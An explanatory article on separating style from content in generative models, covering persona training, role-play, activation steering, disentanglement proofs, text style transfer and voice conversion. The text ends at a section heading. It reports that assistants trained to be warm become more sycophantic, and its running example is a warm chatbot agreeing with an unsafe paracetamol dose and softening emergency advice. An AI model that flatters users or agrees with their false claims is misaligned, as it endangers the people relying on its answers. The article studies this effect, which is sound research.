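# Separating style from content in generative models, and the limits of steering a persona

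## What style, content and persona mean in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, speech or images after training on a large collection of existing ones. People who use these models often want to change how the output expresses something but keep what it expresses, such as the same sentence in another voice or the same advice in a kinder tone. Suppose a user with a bad toothache asks a health chatbot how much paracetamol is safe in a day. In a neutral tone, the chatbot might answer, "Adults should take no more than 4 grams in 24 hours. Larger amounts can damage the liver." In a warm tone, it might answer, "I'm so sorry, toothache is miserable. Please don't go over 4 grams in 24 hours, because more than that can really hurt your liver."

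The two answers differ slightly in content as well as tone, because the warm one omits the word "adults". A parent who followed it when dosing a child could do serious harm. If the word were restored, the answers would differ only in tone.

Content is whatever must stay the same when the expression changes, such as the words in a recording, the subject of a picture or the claims in a text. Here it means the dose, the period, the people it applies to and the harm. Style is whatever may vary while the content stays the same. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a study of how to detect AI-written peer reviews, defines style broadly as "How is it being said?", including vocabulary, sentence length, the order of arguments and the statistical habits that can identify an author. Tone is the part of style that conveys an attitude, such as warm, cold or formal.

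A trait is a single lasting tendency in a model's behaviour. A chatbot has warmth as a trait if its replies are sympathetic in every conversation, whatever the topic, whereas a single sympathetic reply only has a warm tone. A persona is the whole character a model presents, including its tone, traits and apparent identity. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word for stable profiles that an observer can recognise again, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Under that narrower definition, a pirate voice used for one reply would probably not count as a persona.

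### Training a persona and playing a role

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, use "persona training" to mean changing how an assistant communicates, for instance how warm, formal or direct it is, while it still presents itself as an AI assistant. Role-play gives the model another identity, such as a therapist, a tutor or a character from a novel. If a user asks a health chatbot whether anyone is really there, a chatbot with a warm persona kindly answers that it is an AI, while one playing Nurse Anna may answer that she has worked on the ward for twenty years. Role-play can therefore change the claims in a text as well as its style.

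The boundary is gradual in practice. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to take on 275 roles, such as gamer, jester and oracle, and had another model grade the replies. A reply counted as fully role-playing if it took on the role and never mentioned being an AI, and as somewhat role-playing if it identified itself as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. When given roles close to an assistant's ordinary work, the models typically role-played only somewhat. As lawyers, for example, they offered legal advice but introduced themselves as language models.

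A model playing a role, such as a nurse, evidently still keeps much of the assistant's character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tracked features, meaning recurring patterns of activity inside a model, that bring out the assistant's characteristic traits. On average, these features were active in 82 percent of samples when the model answered as the assistant and in 57 percent when it played another character, though the rates varied widely between features. In plain storytelling, all but one of the features were active in at most 2.2 percent of samples.

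Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that a model first learns to continue human documents, and that doing this well requires simulating the people who appear in them. Later training refines one such character, the Assistant. On this account, the default assistant is also a role. Persona training edits that default character, while role-play replaces it with another. Anthropic is confident that the account explains an important part of how present assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete.

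### How the models work

A representation is the list of numbers by which a model encodes an input or its own partial output. A screen, for example, represents a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. None of the three stands for lightness, but raising them all by the same amount makes the colour paler. Lightness is therefore a direction, meaning a particular way of changing the numbers together. Models often encode a property of a text or a face as a direction too, in lists thousands of numbers long.

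An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a representation, and a decoder turns a representation into a text, a sound or a picture. One way to change the chatbot's tone would be to have the encoder represent the claims in the neutral answer separately from its tone, then give the decoder the same claims with a warm tone. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of methods for rewriting text, describes a family of systems that work this way, but says it is unclear whether style and content in text can be separated at all.

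Suppose the chatbot illustrates its answer with a watercolour of a pill packet. The picture would probably come from a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's encoder first compresses each training picture into a smaller representation. Training then adds random noise to that representation in small steps until only noise is left, and a component called the denoiser learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a new picture, as *MixDiffusion* (2026) describes it, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. A caption guides this process through layers inside the denoiser. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) describes these layers as adjusting the denoiser's internal representations. The words "watercolour" and "pill packet" both enter through these layers,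 and nothing there marks one as style and the other as subject.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic. The model condenses the text so far into one list of numbers, $h$, with somewhere between a thousand and ten thousand entries. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has a list of its own, $u_v$, of the same length. The score of that token as the next one is

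$$z_v = \langle h, u_v \rangle,$$

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The model converts the scores into probabilities, a random draw picks a token, and the procedure starts again with the longer text. Facts and tone thus pass through the same narrow place. Whatever makes "4" likelier than "8", and whatever makes "sorry" likelier than "adults", has to act through $h$.

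The numbers that arise inside the model on the way to $h$ are its activations, and they build up layer by layer. The usual picture of this comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. Every layer takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

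$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are what the layer's two kinds of component add to it. $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the contribution of the attention heads. Each head gives weight to particular earlier tokens and copies information from their streams into the current token's stream. While the chatbot is producing the dose, heads can bring in "paracetamol" from the user's question. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the contribution of the multi-layer perceptron, a block that processes what the heads have gathered, one token's stream at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, adds that these blocks often retrieve factual knowledge. The stream is a shared channel that does no computation itself, and what one component puts there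 stays until another removes it.

Some recent models differ slightly from this picture. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper on a Chinese family of models, describes a widened residual stream. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of model designs, it consists of four parallel streams for each token. The attention and processing layers still receive a single list of ordinary length, mixed from the four.

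### Prompting, fine-tuning and editing activations

The simplest way to make the chatbot warmer is to prompt it. A developer writes an instruction such as "be warm and encouraging" in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first message. The model's weights stay the same. Its attention heads use the instruction's tokens as additional input, and the effect ends when the developer deletes the instruction.

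Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. For their warm models, Ibrahim and colleagues used 3,667 chatbot replies that another model had rewritten in a warmer tone, under instructions to keep the meaning and the facts, as in the paracetamol pair.

Activation editing changes a model's activations while it writes, without changing the prompt or the parameters. To make replies warmer, researchers add a steering vector, a direction associated with warmth, to the residual stream or to the output of particular attention heads. They usually find the vector by comparing activations on warm and neutral replies. They can adjust its strength, and subtracting it makes replies cooler.

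In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) rate editing activations as more flexible than prompting and as needing far fewer resources than fine-tuning, but strong edits can make the text incoherent. The choice of method also affects which other behaviors change. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more factual errors than the originals. A system prompt with the same warmth instructions also increased errors, but by less and less consistently.

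### Where entanglement comes from

Suppose the user with the toothache adds, "I think 6 grams is fine." The neutral chatbot corrects this, and the warm one agrees. The developer wanted to change only the tone, but the factual content of the answer changed too. This is an example of entanglement, where changing one property also changes another. Entanglement can arise from the training data, from how the model stores information, or from language itself, and the remedy depends on the cause.

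People who want to sound kind often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting others. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise that warm wording and accommodating behaviour therefore occur together in the human text that models learn from, so training a model to use the wording also teaches it the behaviour. If sympathetic people in that text seldom say "no, 6 grams is dangerous", a sympathetic chatbot will seldom say it either. The researchers also suggest that the people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness. Classifiers that recognise style can go wrong for a reason similar to the first. *Style or Content?* (2026) describes how a classifier can use the passage as a shortcut to the style label when each style comes with different passages in training. If the data are the cause, better examples may help. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on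 replies that disagree warmly, as a skilled therapist would, but leave open whether that would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

Even with balanced examples, two properties could interfere with each other inside the model, because they can share parts of a representation. The residual stream has limited room. Each processing block typically has four times as many neurons (individual computing units) as the stream has entries, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons up to that point outnumber the entries by a hundred to one. This shortage of room also helps explain why many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, which Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity. If one neuron in the chatbot responded to both sympathy and quantities, turning it up to make a reply more sympathetic could also change the dose in the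 reply.

Two properties can depend on the same numbers without interfering with each other, though. Raising red, green and blue by the same amount makes a colour paler but leaves its hue unchanged, although lightness and hue both depend on all three values. Attention heads in a language model can likewise write to separate parts of the residual stream and never interact. We therefore have to measure how much tone and facts overlap in each model. Lu and colleagues found that the directions that distinguish personas account for between 19 and 34 percent of the variation in activations across ordinary assistant replies, and they think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. That is a large share, but we can't tell from it how much of the same variation also carries facts. Izawa and colleagues suspect that edits to the residual stream damage the text because knowledge, truthfulness and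 persona all mix there, so they propose intervening on individual heads, before the mixing happens.

Cleaner data and more precise edits don't help when the manner of speaking is part of the message. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) gives the example of a witch in *Macbeth* who foresees evil in a couplet whose rhyme, rhythm and strange vocabulary convey the foreboding. Ordinary prose has the same problem. Turning a positive text into a negative one was long a standard exercise in style transfer, but *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) points out that this changes the meaning while keeping most of the details. Rewriting an expert's text for lay readers can keep the meaning but lose detail.

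If the user has already taken 12 grams, the neutral chatbot answers, "Go to an emergency department now, even if you feel well." A warm version might answer, "It would be lovely if you could pop into an emergency department now, even if you feel well, just to be on the safe side." The destination and the time are the same, but a reader could easily take the second answer as optional. The user could tell from the bluntness of the first how dangerous the situation was. Whoever orders the change must decide whether that bluntness counts as style or content before anyone can check whether the content survived.

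## Deciding what counts as style, and which examples can define it

A model learns what counts as style from its training examples, so if a developer decides that urgency is content and sympathy is style, the examples have to reflect that decision. If every blunt answer is paired with a sympathetic one that is equally urgent, the model can learn to keep the urgency. If the sympathetic answers are milder, it will learn that urgency may be dropped, whatever the developer intended. Linguists define style by theory, but according to *Text Style Transfer*, engineers who rewrite text usually treat it as whatever attribute a labelled collection of texts records, such as formality, so in practice they define style by choosing the examples.

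A theorem from 2019 shows that a model cannot, in general, work out by itself which properties vary separately, however many pictures or texts it sees. Researchers put a great deal of effort into getting models to do this, because a developer could then pick a property to change without first deciding what counts as style.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the boundary

A disentangled representation stores each underlying property of the data, or factor, in its own entry, so changing one factor changes only one entry. In unsupervised learning, the model sees the data without labels for the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised learning cannot find such a representation for arbitrary data.

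Suppose that content $z_1$ is the size of a painted pill packet and style $z_2$ is the brightness of the paint. Both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and they are independent. A function $g$ turns them into a picture, $x = g(z_1, z_2)$. Now mix them:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both mixtures are normal with mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. The pair $(u_1, u_2)$ therefore has the same distribution as $(z_1, z_2)$. The mixing is also reversible, because $z_1 = (u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A generator that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$, converts them back and then applies $g$ will produce the same pictures as the original generator, equally often.

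But if style rises by 1 while content stays the same, $u_1$ rises by $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, and $u_2$ falls by 0.71. A model that stored the mixtures would spread brightness over both entries, so a user who lowered $u_2$ by 1 to brighten the paint would also shrink the packet. This problem can't be detected from the pictures, because a plot of many $(z_1, z_2)$ points is a round cloud with no preferred axes.

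The theorem extends this beyond round clouds. For any $d > 1$ independent factors with a density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every factor almost everywhere. We can build one by stretching each factor separately until it is normal, rotating, and undoing the stretching. A representation that is disentangled with respect to $z$ is then entangled with respect to $f(z)$, and we cannot tell from the data whether $z$ or $f(z)$ is the true set of factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with an infinite amount of data.

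Despite the proof, a learning method might still find the true factors in real pictures, which have structure that arbitrary data lack. Its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, might happen to favour those factors. Locatello and colleagues tested whether six methods of the time had such a bias. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from it. Each variant adds a training penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds (the starting points for the random choices in training) and seven datasets of simple images, such as shapes and toy cars.

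On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting. Five of the six metrics correlated with one another, strongly on some datasets and mildly on others, but the sixth, Modularity, did not correlate with them.

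A practitioner would also need to identify the good runs, but the metrics could not be used for this without labels, because computing them requires the true factors. The researchers tried choosing a setting on one dataset and reusing it on another. This did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3 percent of trials, and in 54.9 percent when they also changed the metric. They tested small models from 2019 on toy images, so we can infer little about current generators from these percentages. The theorem still applies to any method that has only unlabelled data and no suitable bias.

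### What pairs can identify

Now suppose we give the model pairs of pictures that show a packet of the same size at different brightness, and ask for one number that is the same for both pictures in every pair. The mixture $u_1$ fails because it differs between the two pictures by $1/\sqrt{2}$ times the difference in brightness. Size passes, as does any function of size alone, such as twice the size. A constant such as 7 would also pass, so training must also reward outputs that carry information. This leaves only $z_1$, up to a change of scale or labelling.

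von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved the general version. They wanted to explain a common way of training image models, in which engineers crop or recolour a picture and train an encoder to represent both versions alike. Let $c$ be a block of content numbers and $s$ a block of style numbers. The original is $x = f(c, s)$ and the altered version is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. The encoder $g$ minimises

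$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The first term penalises any difference between the two outputs. The second, $H$, is the entropy of the outputs, which is high when they spread evenly over the available range, so it rules out a constant output. At the minimum, $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the output contains all the information about content and depends on style only through content. It does not separate the content numbers, so the dose and the period could share an entry, but this is acceptable for someone who wants to change only the tone.

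Content and style do not have to be independent for this to work. The theorem would still apply if a chatbot were more sympathetic about overdoses than about headaches. In a simulation with five numbers for content and five for style, the researchers measured what fraction of the variation in each set the encoder's output could predict. The fraction was between 0.98 and 1.00 for content throughout. For style, it was 0.07 when the two sets were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. The separation could still be perfect at 0.80, because if the topic largely determines the tone, knowing the topic makes the tone largely predictable. A test that predicts style from a content code will therefore overstate leakage unless it accounts for this dependence.

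The assumptions are demanding, and each restricts either the examples or the medium. The most important is that content is identical within each pair. The warm paracetamol answer in the previous section violates this because it dropped the word "adults". An encoder trained on many pairs like it would have to give both answers the same output, so it would learn to treat the age group as style and ignore whom the dose is for.

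Every style property must also change in some of the pairs, and be free to vary around its current value. If the warm and neutral answers in each pair always had the same number of sentences, length would be treated as content, and a decoder that preserved content would preserve length too. Every combination of content and style must also be possible, though some may be rare. A collection would break this rule if all its warm answers concerned toothache and all its neutral ones concerned overdoses.

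Two further assumptions suit pictures better than words. One is that different combinations of content and style always produce different data, but "That's just great" can be sincere praise or a sarcastic complaint. The other is that the underlying numbers vary continuously and smoothly. The theorem also assumes that the size of the content block is known. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made the encoder's output too small, it held only part of the content, and when they made it too large, it also held style. Some speech systems limit the capacity of the code for words to keep style out of it.

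These assumptions don't involve meaning. "Content" is whatever stays the same within each pair, and the researchers showed this by changing which properties differed. They rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, colours and lighting, and trained encoders on different alterations of them. When the pairs differed in colour, the encoder's output predicted the object's position fairly well (0.61) but hardly predicted its hue (0.10). When they differed by large crops, which shift the object within the frame, the output predicted hue well (0.87) but hardly predicted position (0.09). Hue was therefore style in the first case and content in the second, for the same collection of pictures. The researchers urge particular care in medical imaging. For example, a skin-cancer model trained on recoloured pairs could learn to ignore the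 colour of a mole.

The encoder did not always keep what the pairs held fixed, however. Neither changing the colours nor cropping the picture changes the kind of object, yet the score for recognising it was only 0.42 with colour changes alone and 0.28 with large crops alone. The encoder apparently found easier features that also stayed constant. With both alterations together, the score rose to 0.97. The alterations were also less precise than they looked, since rotating a picture also moves the object. When the researchers changed the underlying factors directly, the score for the kind of object was 1.00 every time. A developer's pairs should therefore vary everything that counts as style, and someone should check what else varies with it.

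### Doing without pairs

Sometimes paired examples, such as a cat and a dog in exactly the same pose, are unavailable. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead use separate collections of pictures, which they call domains. Each picture is labelled only with its domain, such as cats, dogs or wild animals. Content is what the domains share, here the pose, and style is what is specific to a domain, here the breed.

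They need two assumptions in place of the pairs. The first is that the distribution of style differs enough between domains. In the packet example, suppose brightness averages 0 in one collection and 3 in another, while sizes have the same distribution in both. The mixture $u_1$ then averages 0 in the first collection and $3/\sqrt{2}$, about 2.12, in the second. Content must have the same distribution in every domain, so $u_1$ cannot be content.

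This still leaves style open. A model could store size as content and $z_1 + z_2$ as style, and it would lose no information, but its style entry would contain size. The second assumption, differential independence, excludes this. It requires that a tiny change in content and a tiny change in style move the data in perpendicular directions. For a picture, that means multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and adding up the products, which must give zero:

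$$J_c^{\top} J_s = 0,$$

where $J_c$ and $J_s$ list how strongly each pixel responds to each content and style number. Take the simplest possible picture, with just two pixels whose values are $z_1$ and $z_2$. In the faulty model, raising content by a small amount $\varepsilon$ while the stored style $z_1 + z_2$ stays fixed changes the pixels by $(\varepsilon, -\varepsilon)$. Raising the stored style by $\varepsilon$ changes them by $(0, \varepsilon)$. The products add up to $-\varepsilon^2$, so the two directions are not perpendicular and the model fails the test.

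Earlier methods for unpaired collections usually assumed that content and style were statistically independent, or that they affected separate parts of the data. Differential independence requires neither, so the lighting in a picture can depend on the objects in it, and both can affect the same pixels. It does require content and style to move pixels in perpendicular directions, which may not hold for real data. Timilsina and colleagues prove that if the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the model still recovers content, but traces of content can leak into the learned style.

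In their experiments on animal faces, they kept the style fixed and changed only the pose. The generator trained without the condition drew a tiger in one pose and a leopard in another, while the one trained with it kept the same animal. They also tested handwritten digits and human faces. Text would need a different formulation because words, unlike a model's internal representations of them, do not change by tiny amounts.

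Someone still has to decide what counts as style when using the method. Breed counted as style because someone had sorted the animal pictures by type. If someone sorted the same pictures by pose instead, breed could become content.

### Headlines whose style was only grammar

A recent experiment with text went wrong at this point. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) wanted to find out which features of a text influence an outcome, for example which ways of describing a university course attract more students. A lecturer can make a description livelier but cannot change the course's subject, so Wibisono and Wang needed to separate the features she can change from those she can't.

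They first checked two existing style representations on artificial reviews such as "This broccoli is magnificent and flavorful." The content was the item, a food or a drink, and the style was the positive or negative adjectives. If a representation captures only style, a classifier using it should do no better than chance at telling food from drink. With the two existing representations, the classifier was right 97 and 96 percent of the time.

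Their own system learns a content code and a style code together. Training pushes texts with the same content towards the same content code and texts with the same style towards the same style code. It also requires the two codes together to contain enough information to rebuild the original representation. This separated style from content almost perfectly on the artificial reviews. Given the style code, a classifier identified the adjectives every time but told food from drink only 52 percent of the time.

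They then tried 20,000 real news headlines. These had no ready-made pairs, so they had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write two companions for each headline. The first was to keep the content and change the style completely. The second was to keep the "grammatical skeleton" but be about university, without reusing any nouns, verbs or adjectives. For the second, "Queen Camilla is a mom of 2: What to know about her children" became "Professor Thompson is a mentor of 10: What to know about her students".

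The learned style was mostly that skeleton. When the researchers combined the content of one headline with the style of another, the output often copied the sentence pattern of the second but lost meaning from the first. For example, they combined the content of "Court rules NY Democrats gerrymandered district boundaries" with the style of a headline about cash aid that began with "Togo" and a colon. The result, "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City," copied the opening place name and colon but omitted the court and the gerrymandering.

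Wibisono and Wang blame overly narrow style supervision, and the instructions support their explanation. Two headlines with the same sentence structure probably share a style, but two sarcastic headlines can also share a style while having quite different grammar, and no pair in the training set showed this. Better optimisation would not have solved the problem. The researchers prove that a system that perfectly meets all three training requirements separates content from style, but the proof also defines style as whatever the same-style examples share.

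The same-content companions had faults too. One changed "racist fantasy fans" to "Fans of Racist Fantasy", which moves the racism from the fans to the books. A stronger language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still be following an instruction that equated style with grammar. Anyone who collects contrast pairs for a steering vector runs the same risk.

### Goodman's objection

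Better instructions would help only if there is a style to isolate. The philosopher Nelson Goodman cast doubt on this in "The Status of Style" (1975). He starts from the formula that subject is what is said and style is how, and finds it "full of faults". Architecture and most music do not literally say anything, yet they have styles. Literary works usually say something, but they also do other things, and what a work does in one respect can be part of how it does something else. Similarly, when a chatbot's answer about a dose includes "I'm so sorry, toothache is miserable", the sentence expresses sympathy, and that sympathy is also part of how the answer conveys the dose.

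Goodman goes further and argues that, even where saying is the only thing that matters, some notable features of style are features of what is said. Suppose two doctors give the same advice, but one always explains what the drug does in the body and the other always mentions the worst that could happen. Their patients would recognise either of them from a transcript, so most people would call these habits part of the doctor's style. But each habit consists of stating particular facts, so two texts that make all the same claims can't differ in which doctor's habit they show.

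Goodman also denies that every difference in ways of writing is a difference in style. This counts against defining style as whatever can vary while the content stays the same, because misprints and accidents would then count as style. If he is right on both points, the boundary that a model learns from pairs will not match style as critics and readers understand it.

An engineer can accept all of this and still work on style. To make a health chatbot kinder, she needs a list of what must stay the same, but she doesn't need to isolate everything that the word "style" covers. Wibisono and Wang have the user make this list for each application, and everything else can change. Sentiment can therefore be style in one application and content in another. It was style in their food and drink reviews, but they built the examples for a later set of restaurant reviews so that a dish that tasted awful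 should still taste awful after the rewrite. When they rewrote ten of those restaurant reviews in 100 styles each, nine kept their positive or negative sentiment on average. The tenth complained of over-salted chicken, and its rewrites came out mildly positive.

Others set a fixed boundary between style and content. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) defines style by surface features, such as counts of pronouns, prepositions and punctuation marks, and trains a model to rebuild each text from its content words and these features. This definition is clear and easy to measure, but it can treat important information as style. "Take it before meals" and "take it after meals" contain the same number of prepositions, so the counts cannot distinguish them. According to a 2024 overview also titled *Text Style Transfer*, some systems go further and assume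 that each word carries either content or style, never both. In "Go to an emergency department now", "now" carries both, because it gives the time and makes the sentence urgent.

Defining style for a task does not guarantee that sentences meeting the definition exist. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* concludes that if a text cannot take on an attribute without losing content, that attribute is not a legitimate goal for style transfer. Goodman's argument is a good reason to expect such cases, and trying to write the pairs before training anything is the way to find them.

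For the user who has taken 12 grams, a developer who counts urgency as content would reject the version that began "It would be lovely if you could pop into an emergency department". She could instead pair the blunt original with "I know this is frightening. Go to an emergency department now, even if you feel well." This version is warmer and keeps the instruction word for word. It also adds the claim that there is something to be frightened of, and the developer has to decide whether that matters.

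## Speech: separating voice and delivery from the words

A chatbot that speaks can sound sympathetic without adding any claims. For example, it can say "Go to an emergency department now, even if you feel well" more softly and slowly without changing a word. Style and content therefore seem easier to separate in speech than in text, because anyone can transcribe the words and treat the rest as delivery.

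A recording of a spoken sentence contains the words, the speaker's timbre and the prosody. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices saying the same words at the same pitch. Prosody is the pitch, timing and energy of the delivery. Everson and Ostendorf (2026) point out in *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning* that speakers use prosody to signal sarcasm, correct themselves or turn a statement into a question. Engineers usually treat the words as content and the timbre as style, and classify prosody as either, depending on the task.

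Voice, delivery and words are mixed together in the sound of speech. A speaker's throat, mouth and nose strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The resulting outline, called the spectral envelope, distinguishes "ee" from "ah" and also one speaker from another. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped envelopes and pitch between speakers to see which carried more of the speaker's identity. By one automatic measure, recordings that kept a speaker's envelope retained 79 percent of their similarity to that speaker, while recordings that kept only the pitch retained 26 percent. By a second measure, the figures were 92 and 82 percent. Removing the envelope would also remove the vowels, so a system that changes the voice has to learn which aspects of the envelope belong to the speaker and which to the word.

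### How voice conversion works

Voice conversion turns a recording of one speaker into a recording of the same words in another voice. A typical system first computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. A content encoder turns the spectrogram into a code for the words. A speaker encoder turns a recording of the target speaker into a list of numbers that describes their voice. A decoder combines the two into a new spectrogram, which a final component turns into sound.

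It is hard to keep the original speaker's voice out of the content code. Recordings of different people reading the same sentences would help, but they are scarce. *AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains without them. Its decoder learns to rebuild a recording from that recording's content code and a speaker code taken from another recording of the same person. To convert a voice, the user replaces the speaker code with the target speaker's.

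With this training alone, the encoder could copy the whole spectrogram into the content code. The decoder would then rebuild it perfectly, and a user who swapped the speaker code would still hear the original voice. Qian and colleagues prevented this with a bottleneck. Half a second of speech fills 80 × 32 = 2,560 entries of the spectrogram, but their content code represents it with only 64 numbers. Because the decoder already gets the voice from the speaker code, the encoder can leave the voice out of the content code without harming the reconstruction, but it has to keep the words.

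The researchers had to tune the width of the bottleneck, so they tested three widths. For each, they trained a classifier to identify which of 40 speakers a content code came from, where guessing would succeed 2.5 percent of the time. The classifier was right 70.5 percent of the time with the widest code, 12 percent with the width they chose, and 7.5 percent with the narrowest. The narrowest code had also lost some of the words, which made its reconstruction error four times that of the chosen width.

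The theorem on unlabelled data does not rule out separating a speaker's voice from the rest of the speech, because the training recordings are grouped by speaker. This grouping does not separate words from prosody. Qian and colleagues count both as content, so a bored reading still sounds bored after it is converted to a new voice.

Many later systems use discrete codes, in which the encoder represents each moment of speech with one entry from a fixed list, the codebook, rather than with arbitrary numbers. These systems often start with features from HuBERT, a model trained to fill in masked stretches of unlabelled recordings. The raw features take up about 1.2 million bits a second. Choosing among 64 codebook entries takes 6 bits, so at 50 moments a second the code can carry at most 300 bits a second. Engineers can build the codebook by clustering similar features, by training it to reconstruct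 the features, or by training it on transcripts so that a recogniser can predict the written words from the chosen entries.

Current systems combine several of these techniques. *TVTSYN* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) compresses 512 numbers to 8, replaces those 8 with one of 4,096 codebook entries, and trains the result to predict clusters of HuBERT features. The system converts live speech on a GPU with a delay of less than 80 milliseconds.

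### What a content code still contains

Converted speech can sound good even when the content code retains traces of the original voice, because the decoder also receives a speaker code and may learn to rely on that instead. Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) avoided this problem in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* by giving the generator only the content code. If the original speaker is recognisable in the output, that information must have come from the content code. When the code does not specify a voice, the generator produces a plausible one.

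They trained a generator of the same design on each of a wide range of codes, all with 50 steps a second, using the same collection of recorded English. They then compared the generated recordings with the originals. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words per hundred, according to a speech recogniser. They counted only sentences that the recogniser had transcribed correctly from the real recording.

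The experiment measured how well the voice was preserved using the equal error rate of a speaker verifier. This program scores how similar the voices in two recordings are, and accepts them as the same person if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more true matches, and a lower one accepts more strangers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. Each pair consisted of a generated recording and a real one, either by the speaker whose code went into the generator or by someone else. A rate near 0 percent means the original speaker is still recognisable, and 50 percent means the verifier does no better than chance.

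| Code | Training goal | Word error rate | Equal error rate | Pitch correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HuBERT features | Fill in masked speech | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.94 |
| 64 clusters of HuBERT features | Group similar features | 5.8% | 36.0% | 0.40 |
| 64-entry codebook | Reconstruct HuBERT features | 1.4% | 20.3% | 0.84 |
| 64-entry codebook | Predict transcripts | 3.0% | 48.4% | 0.34 |
| 1,024-entry codebook | Predict transcripts | 2.2% | 46.3% | 0.36 |
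| Continuous, 256 numbers | Predict transcripts | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.83 |
| Continuous, 8 numbers | Predict transcripts | 2.4% | 39.7% | 0.35 |

The two 64-entry codebooks have the same capacity, but the one trained to reconstruct features gave an equal error rate of 20.3 percent and the one trained on transcripts gave 48.4 percent. HuBERT features contain the voice, so a codebook trained to reconstruct them uses some of its entries for the voice, which a recogniser does not need to predict the written words.

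Training on transcripts was not enough to conceal the speaker without a bottleneck, though. The continuous code with 256 numbers also learned from transcripts, and its equal error rate was only 8.6 percent. The training rewarded it for keeping the words but did not penalise it for keeping the speaker, and it had room for both. Shrinking it to 8 numbers raised the rate to 39.7 percent. The code therefore needs both supervision, which determines what it must keep, and a bottleneck, which forces out the rest. Once both were in place, size mattered much less. The transcript-trained codebook with 1,024 entries concealed the speaker far better than the reconstruction codebook with 64.

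The transcript-trained codes reduced accuracy. In fast or unusual speech, they sometimes assigned a moment to the wrong sound, and the generator then produced plausible but incorrect speech. If a code confused "fifteen" with "fifty" in dosage instructions, a patient would hear the wrong dose in a clear, natural voice, with no distortion to indicate an error.

The supervision need not come from transcripts. Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, build something like the pairs of the previous section out of ordinary recordings. For each moment of speech, they find the most similar moment in the recordings of every other training speaker, so that they have approximately the same sound in many voices. They arrange the features of speaker $k$ in a table $X_k$ and look for the approximation

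$$X_k \approx C S_k,$$

where $C$ is shared by all speakers and $S_k$ belongs to one. In their analysis, $C$ had only 12 numbers for each moment, so this method has a bottleneck too. It removes the speaker but keeps the pitch pattern: when the researchers plotted $C$, the moments grouped first by type of sound and then, within each group, by pitch. That suits a system that should reproduce the difference between a tired commuter's "good morning" and a radio announcer's.

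### How far to trust 48 percent

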